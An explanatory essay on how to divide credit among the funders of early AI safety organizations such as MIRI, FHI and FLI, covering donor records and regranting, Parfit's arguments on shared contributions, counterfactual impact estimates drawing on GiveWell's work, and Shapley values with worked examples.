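# Dividing credit among the funders of early AI safety organizations

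## Who paid for the first AI safety organizations?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, in the worst case causing human extinction. Before governments and large companies took much interest, the field depended on donations. A few nonprofits and university centers did the work, and a small number of wealthy people and foundations supplied much of the money. Most of the organizations had several funders at once, so dividing the credit means deciding what share of the value of an organization's work to assign to each funder. Credit can be negative, because the funders of an organization that did harm share the blame.

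### The organizations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest of the six main organizations, started in 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. According to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Good Ventures' record of a 2017 grant, MIRI is a nonprofit whose mathematical and computer science research aims to make advanced AI less dangerous.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford in 2005 under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, its first funding was a small portion of the more than £70 million that the philanthropist James Martin gave Oxford that year. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to human survival, followed in 2012. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* names three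 co-founders: the philosopher Huw Price, the scientist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype.

The EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* reports that Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 with Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. FLI campaigns and does policy work, but it also funds other organizations. FLI's *Finances* reports that grants to other charities made up $26.7 million of the institute's $46.2 million in spending in 2025.

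OpenAI began in San Francisco in December 2015. Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, describes it as a company that started as a kind of counterweight to Google and its London AI laboratory, DeepMind. It is the only one of the six that set out to build advanced AI itself. The last is the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group that the computer scientist Stuart Russell started at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016.

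### The funders

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was among the first large donors. His Thiel Foundation supported MIRI in its early years but has given it almost nothing since at least 2021.

Tallinn's giving has been the broadest. According to Kahn, Tallinn supported FHI, MIRI and OpenAI, among others, besides the two organizations he helped to found. He still gives on a large scale. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* puts the grants that his donations funded that year at $51 million. Elon Musk contributed mainly in 2015. He supplied the seed money for FLI's first research grant program, backed OpenAI at its start, and gave to FHI.

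Open Philanthropy entered the field in the same year. It is a professional grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave to MIRI in 2017 and 2021. He also gave to FLI in 2021, and that gift makes him its largest donor by a wide margin.

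FHI had a different set of funders. Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia, lists its largest research funders as the insurer Amlin, Musk, the European Research Council, FLI and the Leverhulme Trust. Crediting only technology billionaires would leave out at least four of FHI's contributors, including James Martin.

Much of the money also passed through intermediaries. In this practice, called regranting, a second organization passes on a donor's money and then appears in the accounts as a donor itself. Tallinn's money was often regranted. Andrew Critch founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) in 2017 as a charity providing free services to university research groups. Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* shows that BERI received about $5 million from Tallinn for its grants program in December 2017. In 2019, BERI put up roughly $2 million to start the Survival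 and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which traces that sum back to Tallinn. SFF collects and evaluates applications, and its donors, mainly Tallinn, then fund the projects it recommends.

SFF later funded BERI in turn. EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists BERI's receipts up to July 2022 as more than $7 million from Tallinn, more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy and more than $1.6 million from SFF. Since most of SFF's grants to BERI were also Tallinn's money, his funding appears in BERI's accounts under both his name and SFF's, and in SFF's earliest accounts under BERI's.

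### MIRI's list of contributors

MIRI's *Top Contributors* page, which MIRI last updated on April 30, 2026, is the closest thing to a public ledger for any of these organizations. Seven of its entries concern the funders above. The right-hand column, which is not part of MIRI's page, shows where the money came from, as far as other records indicate.

| Contributor | Total on MIRI's list | Origin of the money |
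|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $15,925,143 | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Vitalik Buterin | $5,411,216 | Buterin |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $3,372,000 | Mainly Tallinn |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,631,447 | Tallinn |
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 | Thiel |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $1,101,000 | Probably mostly Tallinn |
| Future of Life Institute | $412,252 | FLI's donors |

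MIRI publishes the list to thank people, and it is badly misleading for any other purpose. Open Philanthropy's figure in the middle column is nearly ten times Thiel's, but this doesn't mean Open Philanthropy deserves nearly ten times the credit.

The biggest problem with MIRI's donor list is that it leaves out some donors, since it names only those who gave $5,000 or more and wish to be recognized. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) reports that an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave tokens that MIRI sold for $15,592,829. The same person had given $1.01 million in 2017. These gifts add up to $16.6 million, more than Open Philanthropy's total, but the list has no row for them.

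The table also has no row for Moskovitz, who gave $10 million in his own name early in 2026, or for another anonymous donor who gave $2.9 million at about the same time. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports both gifts. The gifts without a row total about $29.5 million, as do the seven rows in the table. Shares calculated from the published figures would therefore cover only roughly half of the money from large gifts.

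Some of the existing rows credit money to regranters rather than to the original donors. According to SFF's grant list, Tallinn was the source of $2,484,000 of the $2,544,000 in general support that SFF recommended for MIRI between 2020 and 2025. BERI's money is harder to trace because Open Philanthropy also gave to BERI. But Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant was for staff and for work with CHAI, while Tallinn's $5 million went to the program that made grants to others, so most of what BERI passed to MIRI was probably his. Adding the SFF and BERI rows to Tallinn's own gives an upper limit of $6.1 million, which is nearly four times the figure in his row and would put him ahead of Buterin.

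FLI's $412,252 has the same problem. FLI raised that money from other people, and some of it may not have supported MIRI's research. In 2023 FLI paid $162,000 for AI Impacts through SFF's process. AI Impacts is a separate project, but MIRI receives grants on its behalf. If MIRI counts that payment in FLI's row, about two-fifths of the row went to AI Impacts. A future SFF row may also mix Moskovitz's money with Tallinn's, because SFF's 2026 round includes $674,000 from Moskovitz for AI Impacts and one other project, with MIRI as the receiving charity.

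Matching can cause another kind of error, double counting. MIRI's totals for recent contributors include "matching funds leveraged", meaning money that a second donor paid because the first one gave. In MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser, individual supporters gave $1.8 million and SFF added $1.6 million in matching funds. If MIRI credits the match to both the supporters and SFF, the totals for that fundraiser add up to $5.0 million, although MIRI received only $3.4 million. MIRI does not explain whether it counts the match twice.

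Cleaner bookkeeping would fix the double entry, but it would not settle who deserves credit for the matched $1.6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* defines a matching pledge as a commitment to add to outside donations at a set rate, up to a set amount. SFF would not have paid the matched part without those donations, and there would have been no match without SFF's pledge, so both SFF and the outside donors can truthfully claim credit for the money.

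Finally, the list doesn't account for when the money was given. The totals for Tallinn and the Thiel Foundation differ by less than $5,000, so their contributions look equal, even though a dollar in 2005 bought about a third more than a dollar in 2020. Inflation matters less than how much other funding MIRI had at the time. MIRI (2019) reported $1.4 million from Open Philanthropy for 2018 alone, not far short of the Thiel Foundation's total, but the same sum was a much larger part of MIRI's income when it had few other funders. The date of a gift can also differ from when MIRI was able to spend it. The anonymous donor of 2021 allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million a year through 2024 and held back the last $5.6 million until 2025.

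### What the division is for

People have different reasons for asking how to divide the credit, and a method that suits one purpose may not suit another.

A donor deciding where to give next needs to know what more money would achieve, and the past matters only as evidence of that. An organization's room for more funding is the further money it could use well and would not otherwise receive. This room can disappear quickly. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) wrote in its closing statement that its faculty at Oxford had frozen FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020, four years before it closed. During those years, an offer of money could do little for FHI directly, however good its earlier work had been. Tallinn got around this with a 2021 grant of $478,000 for a collaboration between BERI and FHI, which went to BERI. MIRI reported in 2026 that the new gifts and the fundraiser together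 had roughly tripled its reserves. That is good for MIRI and gives the next donor reason to ask harder questions, but neither point reduces the credit due to the people who gave in 2005.

Judging a funder's record means looking backward, and it depends heavily on replaceability, which is how likely it is that someone else would have given the same money, and how much later. The anonymous gift of $2.9 million to MIRI is a small example. MIRI had fallen about $2.6 million short of its $6 million goal, and in January 2026 the donor offered to make up the difference. Moskovitz's $10 million, almost four times the shortfall, came shortly afterwards. In hindsight the smaller gift looks highly replaceable, at least for meeting that goal. But MIRI had been expecting to spend much of 2026 raising money, and nothing in its account suggests that the donor knew the larger gift was coming. Someone assessing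 the donor's judgment should therefore go by what the donor could have known in January, and use what happened later only to assess what the gift changed.

If SFF and the individual donors each claim the whole $1.6 million match, both may be right about their own effect, but adding their claims together would count the money twice.

The third reason is to settle who may call an organization theirs, or who must answer for what it became. Musk's claims about OpenAI are the best-known example. In such disputes the shares do have to add up to the whole, because the parties are dividing one thing. The terms of a gift can also matter more than its size. Buterin, FLI's largest donor, gave without conditions and has no role in its decisions, while Tallinn, who has also given to FLI, votes on them as one of its five directors. Musk's seed money for the first grants gave him no lasting standing at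 FLI. FLI now refuses donations from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and it names his SpaceXAI as one of them.

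## How much difference did a funder make if another might have stepped in?

One way to measure what a funder achieved is to imagine the same history without that funder. The gap between the two histories is the counterfactual difference. NunoSempere, in *Shapley values*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, writes it as a subtraction, which for a funder comes to this:

Counterfactual difference = value of what happened − value of what would have happened without the funder

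The second term is easy to get wrong because other people would change their behavior if one donor's money were missing. If another donor would have noticed the gap and paid, the term has to include that payment.

Suppose an organization's work is worth 100 units, and either of two donors, A and B, would pay its whole cost alone. We set aside for now what else they could do with their money. If A happens to pay, A made a difference of 100 − 100 = 0, because B would have produced the same result. B also made a difference of 0, so neither donor made any difference even though the organization did 100 units of good.

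Now suppose the organization can't open without money from both A and B. Without A, it achieves nothing, so A made a difference of 100. The same is true of B. The two differences add up to 200, twice what the organization achieved.

Numbers that add up to 0 in one case and 200 in the other can't be shares of 100. Splitting the total equally would fix this by giving each donor 50 in both cases, but the philosopher Derek Parfit thought this was a serious mistake, at least for anyone deciding what to do.

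### Parfit's argument against equal shares

Parfit (1984) rejects what he calls the Share-of-the-Total View, on which each person who helps produce a benefit counts as producing an equal share of it. He tests the view on imaginary rescues and lists it first in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*.

In the first rescue, floodwater has trapped 100 miners, and the weight of four people on a platform will raise the lift and save them all. Five people are available, and one of them could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If all five go to the mine and split the credit equally, each gets credit for 20 lives. That is more than ten, so someone who counts this way would choose the mine. Ten people would then die needlessly, because the other four would have saved the miners anyway.

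Parfit considers a revision in which the fifth rescuer subtracts whatever joining takes away from the others' shares. Four rescuers would each get credit for 25 lives, but five would each get credit for 20, so joining lowers the other four shares by a total of 20. Subtracting that from the fifth rescuer's own 20 leaves nothing, so the revised view correctly favors saving the ten.

The patch fails in a second rescue, where only four people can come, the lift needs all four, and one of them could save 50 people elsewhere. A quarter share of the 100 lives at stake is only 25, so that rescuer leaves to save the 50, and the 100 die. To get this case right, the rescuer must also count the 75 lives that joining allows the other three to save. Each of the four then gets credit for all 100 lives, so the credit is no longer divided into shares.

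The remaining measure is the counterfactual difference. Parfit's own rule, C6, is to compare everything that would follow from each available act and choose the one that gives people the greatest net benefit. He accepts that four people can each save the same hundred lives, because each does it "not by himself, but with the help of the others". On this view, the 200 in the two-donor example is not a problem.

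Parfit also accepts that a contribution can count for nothing. Suppose someone can save either J's life or K's arm, and knows that another person will certainly save J if they don't, but that nobody else can save K's arm. Under Parfit's rule, they should save the arm. Saving J would ordinarily be called a great favor to J, but Parfit holds that it should count for nothing in the decision. A donor who pays for an organization that another donor was about to pay for is in the same position as the person who saves J.

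### Gifts that were each enough

Assigning zero to each cause is harder to accept when both causes actually operate. In Parfit's example, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shot made a difference given the other, so by C6 neither X nor Y harmed him. If we stop there, we have to conclude that neither did anything wrong, which Parfit calls absurd.

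His answer is to keep C6 and add a rule about groups. Even if an act harms nobody, it can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, and an act that benefits nobody can likewise be right because it belongs to a set that together does good. The same rule applies to funders. Suppose two donors each gave an organization enough to survive, so that neither gift was necessary. If the organization was harmful, they can't both escape blame by pointing to each other's gift, and if it was good, they can share the praise.

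It is hard to say who belongs to the group. Parfit picks the smallest group whose members could have prevented the result if they had all acted differently. This rule excludes bystanders, but it doesn't always pick a single group. He describes a third rescue in which five people stand on the platform when four would be enough. Any of the ten possible pairs among them could have prevented the rescue by staying away. He admits that the rule needs something more in this case.

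He also appeals to what people knew. Suppose a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart for wounded men, which fills it. A latecomer then adds another pint, and a pint overflows. In hindsight, no single pint was necessary, because the cart would have been full without it. But the first thousand people had good reason to think their water would help, while the latecomer could see that the cart was full and had no reason to pour.

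An organization has room for more funding when it can use more money than it has already raised. The donor who covered MIRI's shortfall in January 2026 could see that MIRI had such room.

Other philosophers dispute the group rule. *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* (2018) discusses the "smallest group" answer, which it describes as popular and attributes in its recent form to Neil Feit. *Overdetermination and Obligation* rejects the idea that an act's wrongness depends directly on what the group brings about, and focuses instead on the intentions of the people acting. If that is right, a funder's reasons for giving matter to praise and blame even when the gift was redundant. None of this helps much in working out each funder's share, since Parfit credits the group as a whole and gives no way of dividing that credit.

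### When a replacement is only possible

Donors seldom know for certain whether somebody else would have paid. Any estimate of the difference a funder made therefore has to account for the chance that another funder would have stepped in, the possibility that it would have done so later, and whatever that other funder does with the money this frees up.

Let V be the value of the organization's work and p the probability that another funder would have stepped in. Let d be the share of V that would have been lost because that funder stepped in later. Let W be the value of what the other funder does with the freed money.

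With probability 1 − p nobody else comes, and the gift makes a difference of V. With probability p somebody does. The organization would then have produced (1 − d)V without the gift, so the gift adds only the remaining dV. But the gift also frees the other funder's money, which adds W. Weighting the two possibilities gives:

Difference = (1 − p)V + p(dV + W)

If V = 100, p = 0.6, d = 0.25 and W = 20, the first part is 0.4 × 100 = 40 and the second is 0.6 × (25 + 20) = 27. The expected difference is 67.

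That 67 is an average over two possible histories, one in which the gift made a difference of 100 and one in which it made a difference of 45. A historian who learned what the other funder would have done would record either 100 or 45. For a donor deciding beforehand, 67 is the figure to use.

The table keeps V at 100 and W at 20 and varies the other two.

| Chance of another funder (p) | No value lost to delay (d = 0) | A quarter lost (d = 0.25) | Half lost (d = 0.5) |
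|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 84 | 89 | 94 |
| 0.6 | 52 | 67 | 82 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 45 | 70 |

Delay matters little when a replacement is unlikely. Raising the share of value lost to delay from zero to half adds only 10 units to the difference a funder made at p = 0.2, but 50 units at p = 1. A funder can therefore claim a lot of credit even if someone else was certain to step in, provided the replacement would have been slow and the early years mattered. With d at 0.25, each ten-percentage-point increase in p lowers the difference by 5.5 units.

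In the bottom left cell, where a replacement is certain and prompt, the gift's only effect is W. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, models a community of funders in roughly this way. In its model, the funders agree about how good every opportunity is, so they behave like one funder with a shared budget. Money given to the best organization then in effect pays for whatever that budget would otherwise have been too small to fund.

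W depends on who the other funder is. If the gift frees money that a foundation then puts into another good safety project, W may be large, and setting it at 60 raises the result in the worked example from 67 to 91. If the other funder would have kept the money and spent it on nothing of value to anyone else, W is zero and the result is 55. V is the same in both cases, and the donors' accounts would not show the difference between the results.

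A gift can also draw in another funder's money, in which case the good that money would have done elsewhere has to be subtracted from the gift's impact. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs donations mainly to global health programs, gives an example in *Revisiting leverage* (2018). A charity spends $5,000 on "magic pills", which causes a government to spend $5,000 distributing them, and together they save 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have used its money to save 250.

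In 2011, GiveWell counted everybody's costs, which gives $10,000 for 1,000 lives, or $10 a life. It later discounted the government's spending by half, since the alternative use of that money was half as effective, which brought the cost down to $7.50 a life. Its 2018 method counts only the charity's $5,000 but subtracts the 250 lives lost elsewhere, so the charity saves 750 lives at about $6.67 each. GiveWell adopted this last method because it is the only one of the three that calculates a counterfactual difference.

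*The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual* extends this point to people who persuade funders. Persuading an ordinary foundation to move $1 million from a useless program to one that yields 10 units per dollar gains 10 million units, because the money would otherwise have achieved nothing. Persuading a careful foundation to make the same grant gains less, because its money would otherwise have done some good.

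### Why the chance of a replacement is hard to know

Every term in the formula is partly a guess, but p is the least certain because it depends on whether another funder would have stepped in, which the gift itself prevented. Once the first donor has paid, nobody else has to decide, so if other funders stayed silent, they may equally well have had no interest or been ready to pay.

GiveWell routinely publishes these guesses, so its record is a fair test of how well anyone can make them. In 2018 it estimated about a 40% chance that a marginal bednet distribution would go unfunded without the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which makes p 0.6, as in the worked example. For a program of preventive malaria drugs, it estimated p at 0.3.

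GiveWell's *The fungibility question* gives more recent figures, which vary by place. GiveWell estimated a 20% chance that one of two large malaria funders would step in to fund the drug program in Sokoto, a state in Nigeria, and a 65% chance in Togo. It valued the Global Fund's alternative spending at about 14% of the program's value. Putting these numbers into the formula with V = 100 and no delay gives 83 for Sokoto and 44 for Togo. GiveWell rated the program nearly three times as cost-effective in Sokoto as in Togo, so the chance of replacement could account for much of the gap, but not all.

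A reader asked why the estimates were 20% and 65% rather than 5% or 80%. A GiveWell employee replied that they were "necessarily subjective guesses". The published ranges support that description. According to GiveWell's *Center for Global Development* (2024), the allowance for other funders' spending lowered the estimated effect of bednets in Uganda by about 32%, with a middle range of 14% to 58%.

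The page announces a $197,000 grant for outside researchers to question funders who might have stepped in, among others. GiveWell worried that some of them would hesitate to answer honestly if their answers became public. A funder has little to gain from admitting it would have provided the money.

An organization that already has funding also tends to look less hard for more. The economist Blattman summarizes a study in which government grants to charities displaced private donations by about 72%, mostly because the charities cut back on fundraising. Similarly, a safety organization with one generous donor may have had no other offers because it never asked for any. In that case, its fundraising record would make p, the chance that another funder would have stepped in, look lower than it was.

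### What counts as evidence

The best evidence comes from gifts that fell through. GiveWell's *What Happened in Areas Where AMF Considered Funding a Distribution* (2016) followed up five bednet distributions that AMF had discussed but didn't fund.

| Place and year | Nets under discussion | What happened without AMF |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria, 2013 | 0.5 to 1.8 million | A major funder stepped in within a couple of months |
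| Senegal, 2013 | About 600,000 | Another funder paid, about six months late |
| Sierra Leone, 2013 | More than 3 million | Several funders paid, six to nine months late |
| Togo, 2012 | 500,000 | At least 18 months' delay, with some areas left out |
| Cameroon, 2013 | 2 to 12 million | About three years' delay, with nets planned for mid-2016 |

Other funders eventually committed money in all five places, so by one count p was 1. But the delays are much more informative. In Sierra Leone the late distribution took place during an Ebola outbreak. In Cameroon malaria cases rose in 2015, and one of GiveWell's informants thought the likely cause was old nets wearing out.

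GiveWell took the five cases as some evidence that AMF's nets do not simply displace other people's nets. The sample is small, and GiveWell had not fully checked whether lack of money caused each delay. Still, the cases show why an estimate of p means little without a date, since somebody else might have paid in two months or in three years.

The harm from a delay depends on the work as well as on the other funders. In a conversation that GiveWell published in 2026, a researcher explained that GiveWell had once assumed net campaigns in the Democratic Republic of Congo would happen anyway, so its money only shortened the wait between them, during which people's old nets would still give some protection. New data then indicated that nets there wear out faster than GiveWell had thought, so a longer wait meant a period with very little protection. That raises d even if no other funder changes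 its plans. For research, the equivalent questions are whether a result would still be worth having two years late and whether the staff would have found other jobs.

A donor's departure can show whether other funders step in, though a gift that fell through would be better evidence. When the United States cut foreign aid by billions of dollars, the Center for Global Development's *Foundations in a World of Falling Aid Flows* described the direct funding response of other donors and foundations as "important but modest". GiveWell (2026) reports that 25 of its grants, totaling about $53 million, went to needs created by the cuts. It says it looked for the most cost-effective gaps and did not try to replace the lost money generally.

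This suggests that using a single value of p for all of a donor's grants can be misleading. A successor picks the best projects first, so the departing donor's most valuable grants may also have been the most replaceable. Something similar happened in Togo, where nets went to the areas with the worst malaria and other areas went without. If an AI safety funder had never existed, other funders might have replaced a tenth of its money but much more than a tenth of the value.

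Refusals and rival offers are weaker evidence, but they are what old correspondence and grant pages tend to preserve. A funder that examined an organization and turned it down was not a replacement at that moment, but how much the refusal lowers p depends on the reason. A refusal because the work wasn't good enough lowers p, but one because the organization already had enough money hardly does, since that reason would disappear without the first donor.

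Another funder's offer suggests that the first donor made less difference. If the offer was firm and covered the same costs at about the same date, then p, the probability that the other funder would have stepped in, is close to 1. An offer that came years later, after the organization had built its reputation with the first donor's money, doesn't show that the other funder would have paid at the start.

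### Choosing between gifts

Although estimating the counterfactual difference involves guesswork, donors have good reason to use it when deciding where to give. Suppose the same sum could fund either the organization in the worked example, worth 100 units with an expected difference of 67, or a smaller one worth 80 that nobody else will fund. Funding the smaller one would do 13 units more good in expectation, but a donor who looked only at what the organizations achieve would choose the larger one.

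Lewars (2026), in *GiveWell just announced the biggest grant in its history*, describes a $276 million grant to AMF for 92 million nets. Lewars writes that, before the grant, GiveWell believed half of those nets would otherwise have had no funder. If GiveWell had expected other funders to promptly buy all of them, the case for the grant would have depended on what those funders did with the money they saved.

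The differences that individual funders made can also add up to more than the whole without any of the figures being wrong. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debate with three judges, in which the winner gets two votes. The win required both of those judges and the debater, so each of the three was responsible for all of it. Each person's figure describes what would have happened without that person. The only error is adding the figures together and treating the sum as an amount of good.

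The usual reply is that donors who all reason this way can make a bad choice together. In the earlier example, an organization worth 100 units needs both A and B. If each can instead spend all their money on a separate safe project worth 30, and each expects the other to do so, both will choose the safe project, because funding the organization alone would achieve nothing. Together they get 60 units instead of 100, even though each predicted the other's choice correctly and neither could have done better by changing only their own.

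Parfit thought this problem was real. In response, he argued that someone who has done the best act available to them alone may not have done what they ought to do. They should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and persuade the group to do so if they can. If the group is a few wealthy donors, persuading them may take only a phone call.

Counterfactual reasoning therefore still works for decisions, as long as the donor counts the phone call as one of the options. Calling B and agreeing to fund the organization together yields 100 instead of 60, so the call makes a difference of 40 and is the better choice by the ordinary measure. The mistake is to treat the other donor's choice as fixed while it is still open. If B has already signed a contract elsewhere, A is right to take the 30. A further problem arises when donors hold back in the hope that someone else will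 pay first, because each donor's p then depends on the other donors' estimates of their own p.

Once A and B have both paid, each can truthfully say that there would have been nothing without its contribution, so the counterfactual difference gives no reason to prefer an even split of the credit to any other. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* warns that careless use of counterfactuals can lead contributors to overcount or undercount their contributions. It recommends the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined.

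## Can the Shapley value divide the credit?

A funder's counterfactual difference is what that funder adds when all the others have already contributed. The Shapley value also counts what the funder would have added if only some of the others, or none, had contributed. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), he described it as a measure of each participant's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". A coalition here is any subset of the contributors, and its value is what that subset would have produced alone.

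A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount they add by joining, taken over every order in which the contributors could have joined.

### A worked example

Suppose funders A, B and C support an organization whose work is worth 100 units. A is the seed donor, without whom the organization would never have opened, so B and C would have produced nothing, alone or together. The organization would have produced 60 units with A's money alone and 80 with money from A and either B or C. The three funders can join in six orders.

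| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 80 | 10 | 10 |

The counterfactual differences are 100 for A and 20 each for B and C, which add up to 140, while the Shapley values add up to 100. B's Shapley value is half its counterfactual difference because B adds 20 only if A has already joined, which happens in half the orders.

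If credit followed the order in which the funders actually joined, say A, B, C, then A would get 60 and the others 20 each. B and C would get full credit for work that their money could not have produced without A's.

### The formula and its four conditions

For larger groups a formula saves listing the orders. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, gives it in a form that amounts to this:

Share of contributor i = the sum, over every coalition S that includes i, of [(s − 1)! × (n − s)! ÷ n!] × [value of S − value of S without i]

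Here n is the number of contributors and s is the number in the coalition. The exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 (0! is 1). The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which the other members of S join first, then i, then everyone else. With three contributors, it is 1/3 for i alone, 1/6 for each pair, and 1/3 for the full group. A's share is therefore 60/3 + 80/6 + 80/6 + 100/3 = 80.

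Shapley reached this formula by writing down what a fair division should satisfy. As Serrano lists them, there are four conditions:

- The shares add up to the value that the whole group produced.
- Two contributors who would add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- A contributor who would add nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- If the work consists of two separate projects, a contributor's share of the whole is the sum of their shares of each project. This is called additivity.

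Shapley proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, his original version had three conditions because he combined the first and third.

The example shows why only one division meets the conditions. Its 100 units break down into 60 that need only A, 20 that need A and B, and 20 that need A and C. Additivity lets us divide each piece separately. B and C add nothing to the first piece, so A gets all 60. A and B are equally necessary to the second, so they get 10 each, and A and C likewise get 10 each from the third. A's total is 60 + 10 + 10 = 80. Any set of coalition values breaks down in this way, although some pieces are negative when contributors duplicate each other.

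Additivity is the hardest condition to defend as a matter of fairness, and Serrano regards it as a mathematical convenience. But the Shapley value can be derived without it. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, describes a proof by the economist H. Peyton Young that keeps the first two conditions and replaces additivity and the third condition with a single requirement: a contributor's share must depend only on what that contributor adds to each coalition.

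The third condition is needed to rule out an equal split among everyone on the list, including bystanders. That split meets the other three conditions, so the third does not follow from them, although NunoSempere writes that it does. Many people seem somewhat drawn to an equal split. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) asked impartial observers to divide money among people whose combinations were worth different amounts. A mixture of the equal split and the Shapley value described the observers' choices well.

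In the second condition, "equal" means equal in effect. If an organization needs both a $10,000 gift and a $1 million gift to open, the two donors get the same share, even if the smaller gift cost its donor almost nothing. In *Shapley values II*, Sempere (2020) wanted credit to be proportional to effort as well, but acknowledged that the Shapley value doesn't provide this.

### If another funder could have started it

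Now suppose C could have started the organization without A. C alone would have produced 30 units, and B and C together would have produced 50. Everything else stays the same, including what each funder gave.

For the orders listed in the table above, A now adds 60, 60, 80, 50, 50 and 50, an average of 58.3. C adds 20, 20, 20, 30, 50 and 30, an average of 28.3. B adds 20 whenever A or C has already joined, which happens in four of the six orders, so B's share is 13.3. A's share has fallen by 21.7 and C's has risen by 18.3, although no funder gave more money. A's counterfactual difference also falls, from 100 to 50, while B's and C's each stay at 20.

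We will rarely know for certain whether C could have done it. But because the Shapley value is additive, we can average the two sets of shares, weighting each by the probability of its case.

| Chance that C could have started it | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 20% | 75.7 | 10.7 | 13.7 |
| 50% | 69.2 | 11.7 | 19.2 |
| 100% | 58.3 | 13.3 | 28.3 |

A seed donor who was probably irreplaceable therefore keeps most of the credit. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of a replacement reduces that donor's credit by about 2.2 units.

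### Sempere's case for using it in philanthropy

Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, argued in 2019 that donors should use Shapley values instead of counterfactual differences. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund project P, which costs $2,000 and produces 15 units, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project that produces 10. If they fund P, each can claim a counterfactual difference of 15, which looks better than 10, even though the separate projects produce 20 units in total and P produces only 15. The Shapley values are 7.5 each for P and 10 each for the separate projects, so donors who compare Shapley values would choose the separate projects.

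The order of giving creates another problem. Alice could wait until Bob has paid for his half of P, then pay for hers and claim all 15 units, arguing that Bob's money achieved nothing until she gave. The Shapley value averages over both orders, so she gains no credit by waiting.

Shapley values can also assign blame to people who made no counterfactual difference. NunoSempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first held back. The first release does all the damage, 10 million units, but any one of the ten releases would have done the same damage alone. Each person's counterfactual difference is therefore zero, but each one's Shapley value is −1 million.

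His examples closest to AI safety funding involve AMF, the bednet charity. In each, AMF spends $1 million and a second funder may move its money as a result. The figures below count a dollar spent on nets as one unit and a dollar spent elsewhere as half a unit.

| Effect of AMF's gift | Total value | Counterfactual differences | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gates Foundation adds $400,000 that it would have spent elsewhere | $1.4 million | AMF $1.2 million, Gates $400,000 | AMF $1.1 million, Gates $300,000 |
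| The British aid department spends elsewhere $500,000 that it would have put into the nets | $1.25 million | AMF $750,000, department $250,000 | AMF $875,000, department $375,000 |

With two contributors, each one's Shapley value is what it would have achieved alone plus half of what the two gain or lose by acting together. In the first row they gain $200,000, so AMF gets $1 million plus $100,000. In the second they lose $250,000 because their efforts overlap, so AMF gets $1 million minus $125,000. The counterfactual differences add up to more than the total in the first row and less than the total in the second.

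In 2020 Sempere applied the same rule to a real case from 2014. A donor had told GiveWell that they planned to give $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should raise about $6 million, while the donor preferred $8 million, so once GiveWell knew of the gift, it had reason to steer other money away from SCI.

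To simplify, Sempere assumes that GiveWell supplies the $6 million itself and that the donor would have achieved nothing without GiveWell's research. GiveWell then gets credit for the first $6 million and half the value of the donor's contribution. If every dollar to SCI did equal good, GiveWell would get $6.5 million of credit and the donor $500,000. If the donor could have done $800,000 worth of good alone, cooperation would add only $200,000, so GiveWell would get $6.1 million and the donor $900,000.

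Sempere then proposes that the donor buy GiveWell's half of the credit, since the donor values extra money for SCI more than GiveWell does. In an example with invented numbers, about $660,000 goes to SCI and the donor pays GiveWell about $340,000 for the credit. GiveWell passes that money to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people.

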